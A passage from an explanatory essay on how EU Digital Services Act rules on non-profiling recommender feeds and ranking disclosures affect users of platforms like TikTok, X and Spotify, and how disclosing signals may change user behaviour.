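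Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that is not based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A list of posts popular in the user's country could qualify. Axios, writing for a mostly American audience, tells readers they can't fully turn off TikTok's algorithm.

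On a feed without profiling, a person's clicks don't affect what she sees next, so she doesn't need to avoid clicking on things to control that feed. But Article 38 applies to the ranking and doesn't stop a service from recording her clicks for other purposes, so she may still be careful if she expects to return to the personalized feed. The feed without profiling also gives her no way to say what she wants, and people who miss good recommendations may soon switch back.

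Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish numerical weights, and most explanations for users contain none. Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a one-page guide to TikTok, lists signals such as likes, searches and whether a person finished a video, but not how much each counts. X's published weights are much more detailed, but they can soon go out of date.

Telling people what a service measures will probably change what they do, as it did in the music-player experiment. Participants never saw the exact weights, and their instructions were about as specific as the explanations that Article 27 requires, so a platform can't avoid the effect just by keeping its weights secret. Exact weights are probably more useful to creators and spammers, who have more to gain from small advantages, than to someone trying to see fewer cat videos.

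When platforms disclose what affects recommendations, users can stop relying on guesses, but some disclosures could make the platform's data less reliable. Platforms can explain their controls in detail with little risk, because most people who learn that "Not interested" works will use it to reject things they don't want, which is what the service needs to know. Spotify's help page, for example, explains that hiding a song has no effect on a person's taste profile, so a listener who has been hiding songs to train the algorithm can exclude them from the profile instead. Disclosing that lingering counts as interest is riskier, since it gives people a reason to hurry past videos they would have enjoyed.
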